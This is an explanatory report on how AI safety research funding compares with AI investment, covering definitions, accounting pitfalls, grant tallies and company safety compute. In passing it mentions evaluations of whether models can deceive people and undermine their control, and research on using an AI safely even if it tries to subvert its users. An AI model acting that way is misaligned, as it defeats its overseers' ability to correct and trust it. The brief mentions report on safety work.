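# Funding for AI safety research compared with investment in AI companies, and what AI researchers think about it

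## What counts as safety research and what counts as AI investment

AI safety research is research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon or pursues a goal its makers never intended. Charitable foundations, governments and AI companies pay for it. Much larger sums go into building and selling AI. Investors buy shares in AI startups, and technology companies spend money on data centres and the chips inside them. People who write about AI policy often compare the two with a funding ratio, in the form "safety gets one dollar for every N that go into AI".

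Published ratios of AI investment to safety funding differ by orders of magnitude, largely because people count different things. Suppose that in one year foundations give $1 million to safety research, AI companies spend $4 million on it in-house, investors put $1 billion into AI startups, and technology companies spend $3 billion on data centres. Dividing startup investment by foundation grants gives 1,000 to one. Adding the companies' own safety work to the grants lowers that to 200 to one. Dividing data-centre spending by the grants alone gives 3,000 to one. A headline writer could fairly describe any of these ratios as "AI spending against safety spending".

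### Sorting research by its aim

Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more, such as write better code or learn from less data. The line between safety and capabilities research therefore depends on purpose. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same test in their survey of researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and they exclude any drop in risk that comes simply from making systems more capable. Without some such rule, almost any improvement in AI could count as safety work, including a better driving model, because it crashes less often.

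Classifying research by its purpose has a weakness, which is that anyone can claim a good purpose. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title term for presenting capability improvements as safety advances, and proposes classifying research by its effects instead. Under this proposal, a research goal belongs to AI safety if measurements can separate progress on it from general gains in capability. This standard is stricter and probably better for the science, but it is hard to apply to a budget. A grant has a stated purpose when it is signed, while its effects appear years later and can be measured only if someone has developed a way to do so. Funding counts therefore have to classify research by purpose and use measured effects as a check.

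Fundamental safety research seeks general understanding or general methods, such as a technique for detecting deception in any language model. It excludes work to test or secure one product, such as checking next month's release for known faults.

The older categories used in science statistics fit safety research only roughly. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the intergovernmental guide to measuring research and development, distinguishes basic research, which has no particular application in view, from applied research, which has a specific practical aim, and experimental development, which is systematic work towards new or better products and processes. Safety research nearly always has some use in view, so little of it is purely basic. The closest match for fundamental safety research is "oriented basic research", the OECD's term for work that should yield a broad base of knowledge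 for solving present or expected problems. However, a general-purpose deception detector would count as applied research, so fundamental safety research falls into two of the OECD's classes. For borderline projects, the OECD suggests asking how far off the application is and how wide the range of possible uses is, and both questions work well for AI.

### Four hard cases

Training on human feedback is the most disputed case. People compare pairs of answers from a chatbot and mark the better one. A separate scoring model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. Safety researchers helped develop the method as a way to get AI systems to do what people want. But people want capable systems, so the same training can also make a system more capable. The essay *Alignment and capabilities* points out that a chess program that wins more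 games is more capable and also does more of what its programmer intended.

Ren and colleagues tested how far safety can be told apart from general capability in practice. They combined a dozen capability benchmarks into one general score for each of 26 chat models, and found that models that ranked high on that score also tended to rank high on tests of alignment with human preferences. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions graded by a language model, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous models. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treat anything under 40% as low. The comparison is a little loose, since a single test usually correlates more closely with a composite score than with another single test. The result shows that scores on these alignment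 tests could rise without any gain in safety, but it does not show that feedback training itself makes a model more capable.

Some people in the safety field go further and object that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes AI more useful and profitable, and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems. Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, disagrees in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He judged at the time that the method mattered little to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He adds that a safety community that avoided everything commercially useful might end up avoiding engineering altogether, and then struggle to put its own later proposals into practice.

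Even if both sides are right about feedback training, the spending on it still has to be classified, and the sensible approach is to split it. Collecting ratings to make the next product more helpful is product development. Studying where feedback fails, for instance when raters cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive one, is safety research. A company that counted all its feedback training as safety could report a far larger safety budget without changing any of its work.

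Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network when it produces an output, raises a different problem, because the same experiment can serve several purposes. Imagine three teams that each work out how a model does arithmetic. One wants to learn to spot a model that hides its reasoning, one wants to make the model better at sums, and one is curious. Classified by purpose, the first team is doing safety research, the second is doing capabilities research, and the third is doing neither. A commenter on Richard Ngo's essay *Defining alignment research* classifies the curious academic's work this way, calling it basic science. Ngo, however, argues in the essay that research explaining deep learning in a principled way deserves support on safety grounds, because ignorance of how networks function is a core barrier to making advanced AI safe.

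In practice, whether a study counts as safety research tends to depend on how its funder labels it. The arithmetic study appears in the safety total if a safety foundation pays for it, but probably not if a national science agency funds it under a general computing programme. Counts that start from safety funders' grant lists will therefore miss some relevant academic work, and there is no straightforward way to estimate how much.

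Security testing before a product launch is clearly safety work, but it is less clear whether it is research. According to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, these tests typically check whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks, or carry out AI research on its own. Some developers also test whether the model can deceive people and undermine their control.

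The OECD excludes routine tests, even when research staff run them, and standard methods of security verification from research and development. It includes devising a new or substantially better test. Under that rule, designing a new bioweapons test for AI models counts as safety research, and as fundamental safety research if the test works on many models, but running an established test on the latest model does not count as safety research.

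Clinical trials are a decent counterargument. By convention, the OECD counts the first three phases as research, although each trial examines one product, and a new AI model may be about as unpredictable as a new drug. By that analogy, the first serious examination of a much stronger model would be research, but the twentieth run of the same checks on a minor update would not. Even then, testing one product is not fundamental safety research. Ordinary cybersecurity, such as guarding customers' passwords, belongs in neither category, but new ways to stop thieves from copying a dangerous model plausibly belong in both.

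The surveys differ on whether policy research counts as safety research. Grace and colleagues list it among their examples, but *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) leaves out policy and governance to keep to technical work. The OECD's rule is useful here too. Under it, work that gives decision makers a thorough knowledge of social, economic or natural phenomena counts as research, but policy advice, legal advice, public relations and close support for legislation do not. So a study of whether licensing reduces accidents in other dangerous industries is research, and it is safety research if its authors want to reduce the risks of AI. Drafting a licensing bill and lobbying for it may be worthwhile, but they are not research.

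Safety funders pay for much besides research, such as campaigns, courses and conferences. The OECD does not count raising and distributing research grants as research either. A figure for "AI safety funding" may therefore be much larger than a figure for AI safety research from the same funders in the same year.

### Kinds of money

The money on both sides of the ratio comes in several forms, and the people who provide it want different things.

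| Kind of money | Who pays | What the payer expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grants | Foundations, wealthy donors, public science agencies | Research results, usually published; no repayment |
| Government budgets | Taxpayers, through ministries and public institutes | Public safety, national security, expertise for regulators |
| Company research spending | AI companies, out of revenue or investors' money | Better products, or products safe enough to release |
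| Purchases of shares | Venture capital firms, technology companies, other investors | A financial gain; sometimes a business partnership |
| Capital expenditure: lasting assets such as data centres and chips | Cloud and AI companies | Years of income from selling or using the computing power |

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety among foundations. Public funders include the US National Science Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also employ their own safety researchers. Grants are modest by the AI industry's standards. O'Brien and colleagues took $10 million over two years as a practical amount when they asked experts which safety topics a funder could advance.

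Company research spending is the hardest to see from outside. It consists largely of wages and research compute, the computing power a company uses for research and development rather than for serving customers. In its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that the public should be able to track how compute is allocated. That would help, but a safety team's share of compute could differ from its share of spending, because the team may need many people and few chips, or the reverse.

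Private investment is the money investors put into privately held companies in return for shares. Investors in AI startups include venture capital firms, which raise money from pension funds and other institutions to buy stakes in young companies, and large technology firms, some of which also sell the startups chips or cloud computing. The AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University, gives figures for private investment and a wider total that includes mergers and public offerings.

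Money spent on a company's shares does not always reach the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, covers both new shares and shares that existing owners want to sell. Anthropic receives nothing from the owners' sales, so those sales do not pay for any research.

Adding the categories together creates a worse problem, because the same money can be counted more than once. Suppose an investor buys $100 million of new shares in a startup, the startup pays $60 million of it to a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company spends that $60 million on chips. Adding up share purchases, company spending and capital expenditure gives $220 million of "AI investment" from the original $100 million. Safety spending overlaps with investment too, since investors' money also pays the wages of a startup's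 safety team.

The ratio of safety funding to AI investment is also limited as a comparison because investors who buy shares hope to get their money back with a profit, while foundations that make grants do not. The distinction is slightly less clear for Anthropic. It is a public benefit corporation, which means it is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of AI, but its investors still hold shares they can sell.

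### Three accounting distinctions

The ratio of AI investment to safety funding depends on whether it counts money raised or money spent. Suppose a startup raises $100 million by selling shares in January and spends $15 million of it by December, while a safety laboratory receives $1 million and spends all of it that year. The ratio is 100 to one for money raised and 15 to one for money spent. The higher ratio includes $85 million that the startup has available but did not use that year.

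The gap between money raised and money spent can be just as wide in real accounts. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as showing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. On these figures, it would be a large error to treat the $141 billion as money already spent on building AI. Anthropic has still spent more than the $10 billion difference since its founding, because customers' payments also cover costs.

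Comparing a running total with a yearly figure gives a misleading ratio. A foundation that gives $10 million a year to safety research for eight years can truthfully advertise $80 million. If a journalist compares that total with the $400 million an AI company raised this year, the ratio is five to one, but comparing the yearly figures gives 40 to one. The same mistake can also overstate the gap. If the company has raised $1.2 billion over its lifetime, dividing that by one year of grants gives 120 to one.

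A commitment is a promise of money, often over several years, and a disbursement is money paid out in a given year. For example, a foundation might pledge $50 million to safety research over five years and pay $10 million in the first. An AI company might sign a six-year, $600 million contract for computing power and pay only $20 million in the first year because the data centre is still under construction. The ratio of AI investment to safety funding is then 12 to one for commitments and two to one for first-year disbursements. Comparing the company's whole contract with the foundation's first-year payment gives 60 to one, which is an easy mistake to make because companies announce contracts and foundations list payments.

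Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it holds. The company can meet them only from future revenue or new fundraising, so whether it pays depends on how well the business does.

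## Counting grants and public money for safety research

No statistics office publishes a yearly total for AI safety funding, so people in the field compile their own by adding up the grants that foundations disclose, guessing at the rest, and looking for government programmes. The entries in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list kept up to date by Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for safety projects, sum to about $566 million of private giving in 2025 and about $1.85 billion in 2026, though the 2026 figure is partly a forecast. Governments probably add less than $150 million a year. All three figures include plenty of work that isn't research.

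### Building a total from grant lists

Counts of safety grants draw on public databases published by Coefficient Giving and by smaller funders such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Manifund has merged many of these lists into a database called Trace, which held more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders at its launch in August 2026, according to *Announcing Trace*. Software collects most of the records, and an AI model assigns most of the cause labels, which Manifund warns may be inaccurate. Where a funder reports nothing, Manifund enters a guess and marks it as an estimate. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a fast-moving fund with about one full-time employee, individual grants account for only 9% of the $47 million on record.

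Even good grant databases can lag behind actual funding. At the start of November 2026, Coefficient Giving's two relevant grant lists showed $287 million for the year so far. They left out $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, more than $70 million for the research lab Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Adding these gives a total of about $527 million. That is about half of the $1 billion or more that the foundation expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The rest may be unlisted grants or grants still to come, and outsiders can't yet tell which.

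The total also depends on which grants are counted, and one such decision can outweigh all the others. In March 2017 Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million for general support. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Coefficient largely funds, puts total donations to AI safety in 2017 at around $9 million, so it must exclude the OpenAI grant. Including it would make the total more than four times as large. Either choice is defensible, since OpenAI was a nonprofit with a stated safety mission and was also trying to build more capable AI.

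Coefficient has recently made this sorting harder by investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default, Coefficient and its main backer donate their shares in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep their AI policy funding independent of any financial interest in them. A careless count could include the same money under both AI safety and malaria.

Multi-year grants need to be spread over their terms to estimate annual funding. Coefficient's grant to Redwood covers two years, and its $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. Counting both in full when signed would add $138 million to the 2026 total, while spreading them evenly would add about $58 million a year. Often the funder hasn't fixed the period. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to safety grants over "three to seven years", which could mean anywhere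 from €7 million to €17 million a year. Manifund estimates roughly $10 million a year.

Some promised money never arrives, and some has to be returned. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. The plan seems not to have gone ahead, and the foundation's website no longer mentions it. The FTX Future Fund recorded about $32 million of AI safety grants between February and August 2022. Its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt that November, and some recipients of later grants had to return the money.

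The next step is to avoid counting money twice when it passes from one funder to another. The safety lab FAR.AI gathered more than $30 million of commitments in 2025 from backers that include Coefficient, SFF and the foundation Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Adding that total to the funders' own lists would double-count the money. Another of the lab's backers, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, so a small part of that money may have passed through three sets of accounts.

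Joint programmes can also be counted more than once. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google.org and a UK government research agency together offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI systems. If each of the five announced the programme, adding up their announcements could count the same money five times.

### The counts from 2014 to 2024

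*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early estimate published by the Centre for Effective Altruism, was based on organisations' budgets rather than funders' grants. It covered groups working explicitly to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, and counted only part of the budget of any group that also did other work. It excluded near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science on topics such as software verification, however relevant.

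On that definition, the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Spending reached $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some kind of safety programme. The estimate's forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million, close to the later figure of $9 million from 80,000 Hours, although the two may not cover the same spending.

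The 2017 estimate tried to count money in the year the work happened. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, awarded a batch of research grants in 2015. Because money takes months to get through university bureaucracies, the estimate assumes that the recipients spent none of it that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. This is more careful than the method in most later work, which tends to use the date of the grant.

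For researchers at companies, the calculation used a cost of $300,000 each, including overheads and computing power, and drew on conversations about how much of their time went on safety. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* points out that, with this method, if a lightly funded researcher at a nonprofit moved to OpenAI, the field's measured spending on that person would rise about tenfold, even if the research stayed the same. Several key researchers made such moves in 2016.

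Later counts mostly start from funders. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety, SFF about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants to individuals, about $4 million, for a total of roughly $80 million. The Long-Term Future Fund's figure takes some work to calculate because the fund supported several causes and only about two thirds of its grants concerned AI. The fund also got around 40% of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy, so transfers between the two have to be subtracted to avoid double counting.

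Such a total leaves out company and university research. One can estimate what a company spends on its safety team by multiplying headcount by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover taxes, offices and equipment. For 2023, with 10 to 40 safety staff at Anthropic, 5 to 20 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a handful at the startup Conjecture, this method gives about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate was probably low even then, since doubling salaries allows little for the cost of running experiments on large models. Similar estimates for academic work that safety funders don't pay for are highly uncertain, ranging from $220,000 to $64 million a year depending on how much related research is counted.

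Outsiders found about $111 million in grants for 2024, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from SFF, $10 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and $9.9 million from a one-off OpenAI grant programme. But Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since stated that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means training people and supporting the institutions they work in. That is about 50% more than the outsiders' total for all funders, and replacing the $63.6 million with it nearly doubles the 2024 total, to about $216 million.

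Wider scope probably explains much of the difference, along with multi-year commitments and grants missing from the public list. It would be a mistake to treat the gap between the $111 million and a 2025 figure on the broader definition as growth. Coefficient's own series is safer for measuring growth, and it rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025.

### Private funders in 2025 and 2026

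The figures below come from the November 2026 edition of the bulletin. The last row is simple addition, with the overlaps left in.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | The foundation's own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate from statements about planned grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target on an old hiring page |
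| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | Target in a job advertisement |
| SFF | $35m | $64m | Grant recommendations, mostly public |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Expected size of its first round |
| AISTOF | About $15m | $40m | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Grants up to 1 November, scaled to a full year |
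| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | About $10m | Jan Beckers' €50m, spread over several years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Donations up to 1 November, scaled to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Money left by its predecessor |
| Sum | $566m | $1,852m | |

Coefficient supplies 72% of the 2025 sum and 54% of the 2026 one, so the definition used for its grants matters more than everything else in the table. The $409 million for 2025 combines two of its public lists, with $324 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from one for global catastrophic risks in general. Some of the $85 million presumably has little to do with AI. The foundation itself gives a figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and it privately told 80,000 Hours that it had given over $400 million. These figures range from about $350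 million to $410 million, which is a narrow range for this subject.

The $1 billion for 2026 is harder to judge. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this work, slightly more than it committed in all of 2025. Recipients will spend much of that in 2027 and later. When commitments are this large, signing a few of them in January instead of December could change the yearly total by more than most other funders give.

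The least certain entry is the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, which is Manifund's estimate of what the total might be by the end of the year. In June 2026 the foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience. The term covers defences against biological and cyber attacks and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of AI models. By 1 November the foundation still hadn't published a list of these grants. Across all its programmes, it had reportedly approved over $750 million in grant agreements by late September but had paid out nearly $200 million. Without the foundation's entry, the 2026 sum would be about $1.6 billion.

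Several other entries are based on funders' goals rather than confirmed grants. Longview, which advises wealthy donors on where to give, once aimed to direct $200 million in 2026, but it has taken down the page stating that goal and now promises only that the year will be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million across AI safety, animal welfare and other causes. Astralis, which pools donors' money for work in Europe and Asia, had "mobilized" more than $60 million by August, which could mean the money was raised, promised or granted.

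Forecasts can also be too low. SFF expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round, but ended up recommending $63 million across 115 grants. Part of the reason is that a second donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is paying for $29 million of the round. He also promised about $5 million to Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which part-time evaluators recommend grants to several donors at once. Moskovitz's fortune also funds Coefficient, and it isn't clear whether Coefficient's $1 billion includes any of this money.

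That is the largest identifiable overlap. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began giving grants at scale in 2026, gets part of its funding from a Coefficient grant, so some or all of its $11 million could be counted twice. AISTOF had given $2.8 million through Manifund by November, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons. Removing all these overlaps lowers the 2026 total by about $50 million, or less than 3%. The only overlap with a clear figure for 2025 is the $1.75 million that AISTOF gave through Manifund. There could be more overlap involving Longview and Astralis, since they direct other people's money and don't publish full lists.

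Omissions, however, lower the table's totals. The table leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which gave $7 million in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which distributed most of its roughly $10 million in 2024 and 2025. It has no 2025 figure for Astralis, although Astralis granted more than $30 million in its first 18 months. It also leaves out individual donors who don't report their donations. On balance, the $566 million for 2025 looks about right for AI safety funding in the broad sense, perhaps slightly low. The 2026 figure could easily be off by a few hundred million dollars.

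### The share for fundamental technical research

Much of the broad total does not fund research. BlueDot, for instance, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, and $5.7 million of its $9.15 million went to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity.

In 2025, Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, gave just over $10 million to 27 projects, mostly at universities, on the basic science of AI safety, an average of around $370,000 per project. The programme made up less than 2% of that year's private giving.

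Other funders paid for similar work, so 2% is a minimum. Open Philanthropy opened a $40 million call for technical safety research in early 2025. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood Research received $36 million from the same foundation in November of that year. Redwood works on general problems, such as how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to subvert its users. The three amounts add up to $86 million, or 15% of the year's total.

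That figure could be too high or too low. It could be too high because some projects under the $40 million call may have been too narrow to count as fundamental, the call and the Redwood grant may overlap, and Redwood's money may cover more than one year. It could be too low because it leaves out university groups and labs with smaller grants. A reasonable guess for 2025 is between a tenth and a quarter of private safety funding, or roughly $55 million to $140 million.

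The share doesn't seem to have changed much in 2026, although the amounts have. Coefficient's commitments to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute come to about $240 million, or 13% of the expected total, before counting smaller commitments. These commitments are so large that the field's research budget now depends heavily on how fast a few organisations can hire.

More theoretical work still gets very little funding. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that accept correction from people, a problem that safety researchers have discussed for over a decade. In its first round, in 2026, the fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants.

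### Government programmes

Governments usually announce multi-year budgets for institutes and programmes, and rarely publish how much of the money goes to research. The table below converts the main announcements into rough yearly amounts, at about $1.25 to the pound.

| Programme | Announced budget | Rough yearly amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | £100m at the start in 2023; about £50m a year since | $63m |
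| The institute's Alignment Project, with private partners | Over £27m | $34m if all paid in one year |
| Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | £59m | $18m, assuming four years |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years | $7m |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9m over four years | $5m |
| US institute at NIST, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $10m in 2024 | $10m |
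| EU AI Office, evaluations | €9.08m | $10m if all paid in one year |

These come to about $147 million a year, which is a high estimate because it counts all of the Alignment Project and EU money in a single year. Much of the total also pays for work other than research, such as the UK institute's routine tests of companies' new models.

The Alignment Project and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme come closest to fundamental research. The Alignment Project gives grants for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, while Safeguarded AI aims for mathematical guarantees about how a system will behave. The Alignment Project's £27 million isn't all public money, however. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF, and nobody has published how much each contributed. Some of the total therefore counts as company spending, and some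 is already included in the table of private funders.

The NSF's funding is mixed in the same way. Its programme on safe machine learning offered $20 million across 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. A newer programme, AI Forge, which the NSF runs with the US military research agency DARPA and with help from CAISI, funds university research on interpretability, robustness and the control of AI systems. Awards in its second cycle are worth about $1.5 million each for one year. The number of awards has not been published, so the total is unknown, but even 20 awards would come to only $30 million.

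Donated computing power should be counted separately. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents, and valued the contribution at $250 million over five years. By Nvidia's estimate, that is $50 million a year, not far below the UK institute's budget. But the contribution comes from a private company that set the valuation itself, and researchers can't use it to pay salaries.

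Public money for safety research exceeded philanthropic funding in 2023 only if announcements count in full on the day governments make them. The UK announced £100 million that year, worth about $125 million, while the three main philanthropic funders gave roughly $80 million. But the UK announced the money in April for a team that didn't yet exist, and it can't have spent most of it by December. Even at the UK institute's later rate of £50 million a year, public spending would have been below philanthropic giving.

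The claim is false for 2025 under any counting method. The full multi-year value of every programme in the table, using the UK institute's initial £100 million, plus $20 million from the NSF and $10 million from an earlier DARPA programme, comes to about $339 million. Coefficient alone committed more than that in 2025. Public money grew quickly from almost nothing and gave the field an important second source of support, but philanthropy has grown faster since.

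A broader definition of safety research could still reverse the result. In June 2023 the UK's research councils gave £31 million to a university consortium on responsible and trustworthy AI. If that grant counts as safety funding, so does a good deal of ordinary computer science funding across Europe and North America, and the public total would rise by an amount nobody has worked out.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that philanthropy has a natural role here because governments move more slowly. He also said that the new government institutes have struggled to keep staff. Berger has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the budgets are consistent with it.

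### Running totals are not yearly figures

Critics of the field often cite donations to organisations that warn about catastrophic risks from AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has spent years mapping these organisations and their donors. By late 2025 Weiss-Blatt had documented hundreds of groups and more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, as Fortune (2025) reported. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used the research to argue that donors had manufactured public distrust of AI.

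Weiss-Blatt's map of October 2026 gives a total of $2.879 billion. This is a running total, about five times private giving in 2025, so comparing it with a single year of AI investment makes the ratio of investment to safety funding about a fifth of what it should be. The map also covers a network of organisations, many of which campaign for strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI development, so it is useful for studying political influence but is a poor measure of research funding.

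The total is plausible. Trace, which also counts all years together, listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in August 2026 and $3.5 billion by November. 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists had given less than $5 billion to the field by the middle of 2026. Growth in such totals is not necessarily new funding, since Trace's rise of $700 million in under three months may come from older grants that Manifund has only just found and entered.

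Unspent gifts also complicate the count. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Buterin. A map of donors could reasonably include the whole gift, but the relevant figure for comparison with a year of AI investment is the institute's annual grants, which came to $7 million in 2025.

### Promises tied to AI company shares

The largest sums in this debate have not been paid. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, a commitment worth about $112 billion since the company's stock market listing in November 2026. The pledge covers all causes, isn't legally binding, and doesn't specify how much should go to AI safety or when. The money could go to malaria nets, medical research or universities, over several decades.

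Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, projected in May 2026 that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10% of that each year, the total would be around $40 billion, which Berger compared to "four or five Gates Foundations". 80,000 Hours cites a range of $37 billion to $100 billion a year from the same work. These figures also cover giving to every cause, and they include the OpenAI Foundation, whose expected grants for 2026 are already in the table of private funders.

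Even 5% of the $37 billion would be $1.85 billion, as much as all the private funders in the table expect to give in 2026. For AI safety to receive that much, the shares have to hold their value, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that existing donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to the same risk of a fall in value. The new donors also have to choose AI safety over other causes, and foundations have to find enough staff to assess the grants. Berger told Smith that Coefficient has "basically no idea" how much will come, because the donors are a collection of individuals.

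A funding ratio for 2025 or 2026 should therefore exclude the pledges and count only the grants made from them. Those grants can take a long time. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, has shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars but made no AI safety grants in 2025.

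## Estimating what AI companies spend on safety research

AI companies' in-house safety research may now cost about as much as all safety grants combined. Outsiders have to estimate this spending because no leading company is known to publish a yearly safety budget, and each decides for itself what counts as safety work rather than product work. The limited evidence includes a week of computing figures from Anthropic, a newspaper columnist's tally of staff, a promise OpenAI made in 2023, and a figure OpenAI gave in 2026 for the cost of its monitoring. It suggests that Anthropic spent roughly $600 million on safety research in the first half of 2026, though the true figure could be half or double that.

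### One week of compute at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its research compute between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This is the closest publicly available number to a direct measurement of a company's safety effort.

The estimate came out days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down together. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company measures compute because AI development runs mainly on chips and because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to the process. Outsiders could therefore use compute to check whether companies were keeping an agreement. Anthropic discussed agreements that would reserve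 compute for safety or limit how much of it AI research agents get.

The 6% is a share of research compute only, and a different denominator would change it considerably. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sketches a full disclosure for an invented company. The company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research, 4% for classifiers that watch for misuse and 21% for customers, while 7% sits idle. If all the "other research" is safety research, the company could truthfully report that safety takes 4% of its compute, 6% of its research compute, or 8% of its compute if the misuse classifiers are counted as safety.

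Safety's share of Anthropic's total compute may be near 4% too. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses the company's stock market filing to estimate that serving paying customers accounts for no more than 27% to 38% of its compute spending. If all the rest went to research, 6% of that would be about 4% of the total. Some of the rest presumably goes to free users and internal tools, which would make safety's share lower.

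One week is a short time over which to measure safety's share of compute. In a passage Gan quotes, Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning the company can move chips between uses as its needs change. For example, if the safety teams used 6 units of compute every week, their share would be 6% in a week when the company was also training a big new model and research used 100 units in total. When the training run ended and the total dropped to 60 units, the share would rise to 10% without any increase in safety research. Anthropic presented its figures as a snapshot and expects them to shift if companies agree to slow down.

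In the same week, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute, twice the share used for safety research. The two shares may overlap because AI agents can also do safety research, so adding or subtracting them isn't useful.

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations check measures like these, with about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have, but the public may still see little of the evidence. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got unusually deep access to study a different question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions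 and disclose which findings depended on redacted material. An audited safety share might well be published in the same way, by a credible source but without the underlying calculations.

### Who decides what counts as safety

Logging how many hours each chip runs is easy compared with determining what the chip was used for. Gan notes that a cloud provider can tell whether a job trains a model or serves customers, but that it is harder to distinguish safety research from capabilities research.

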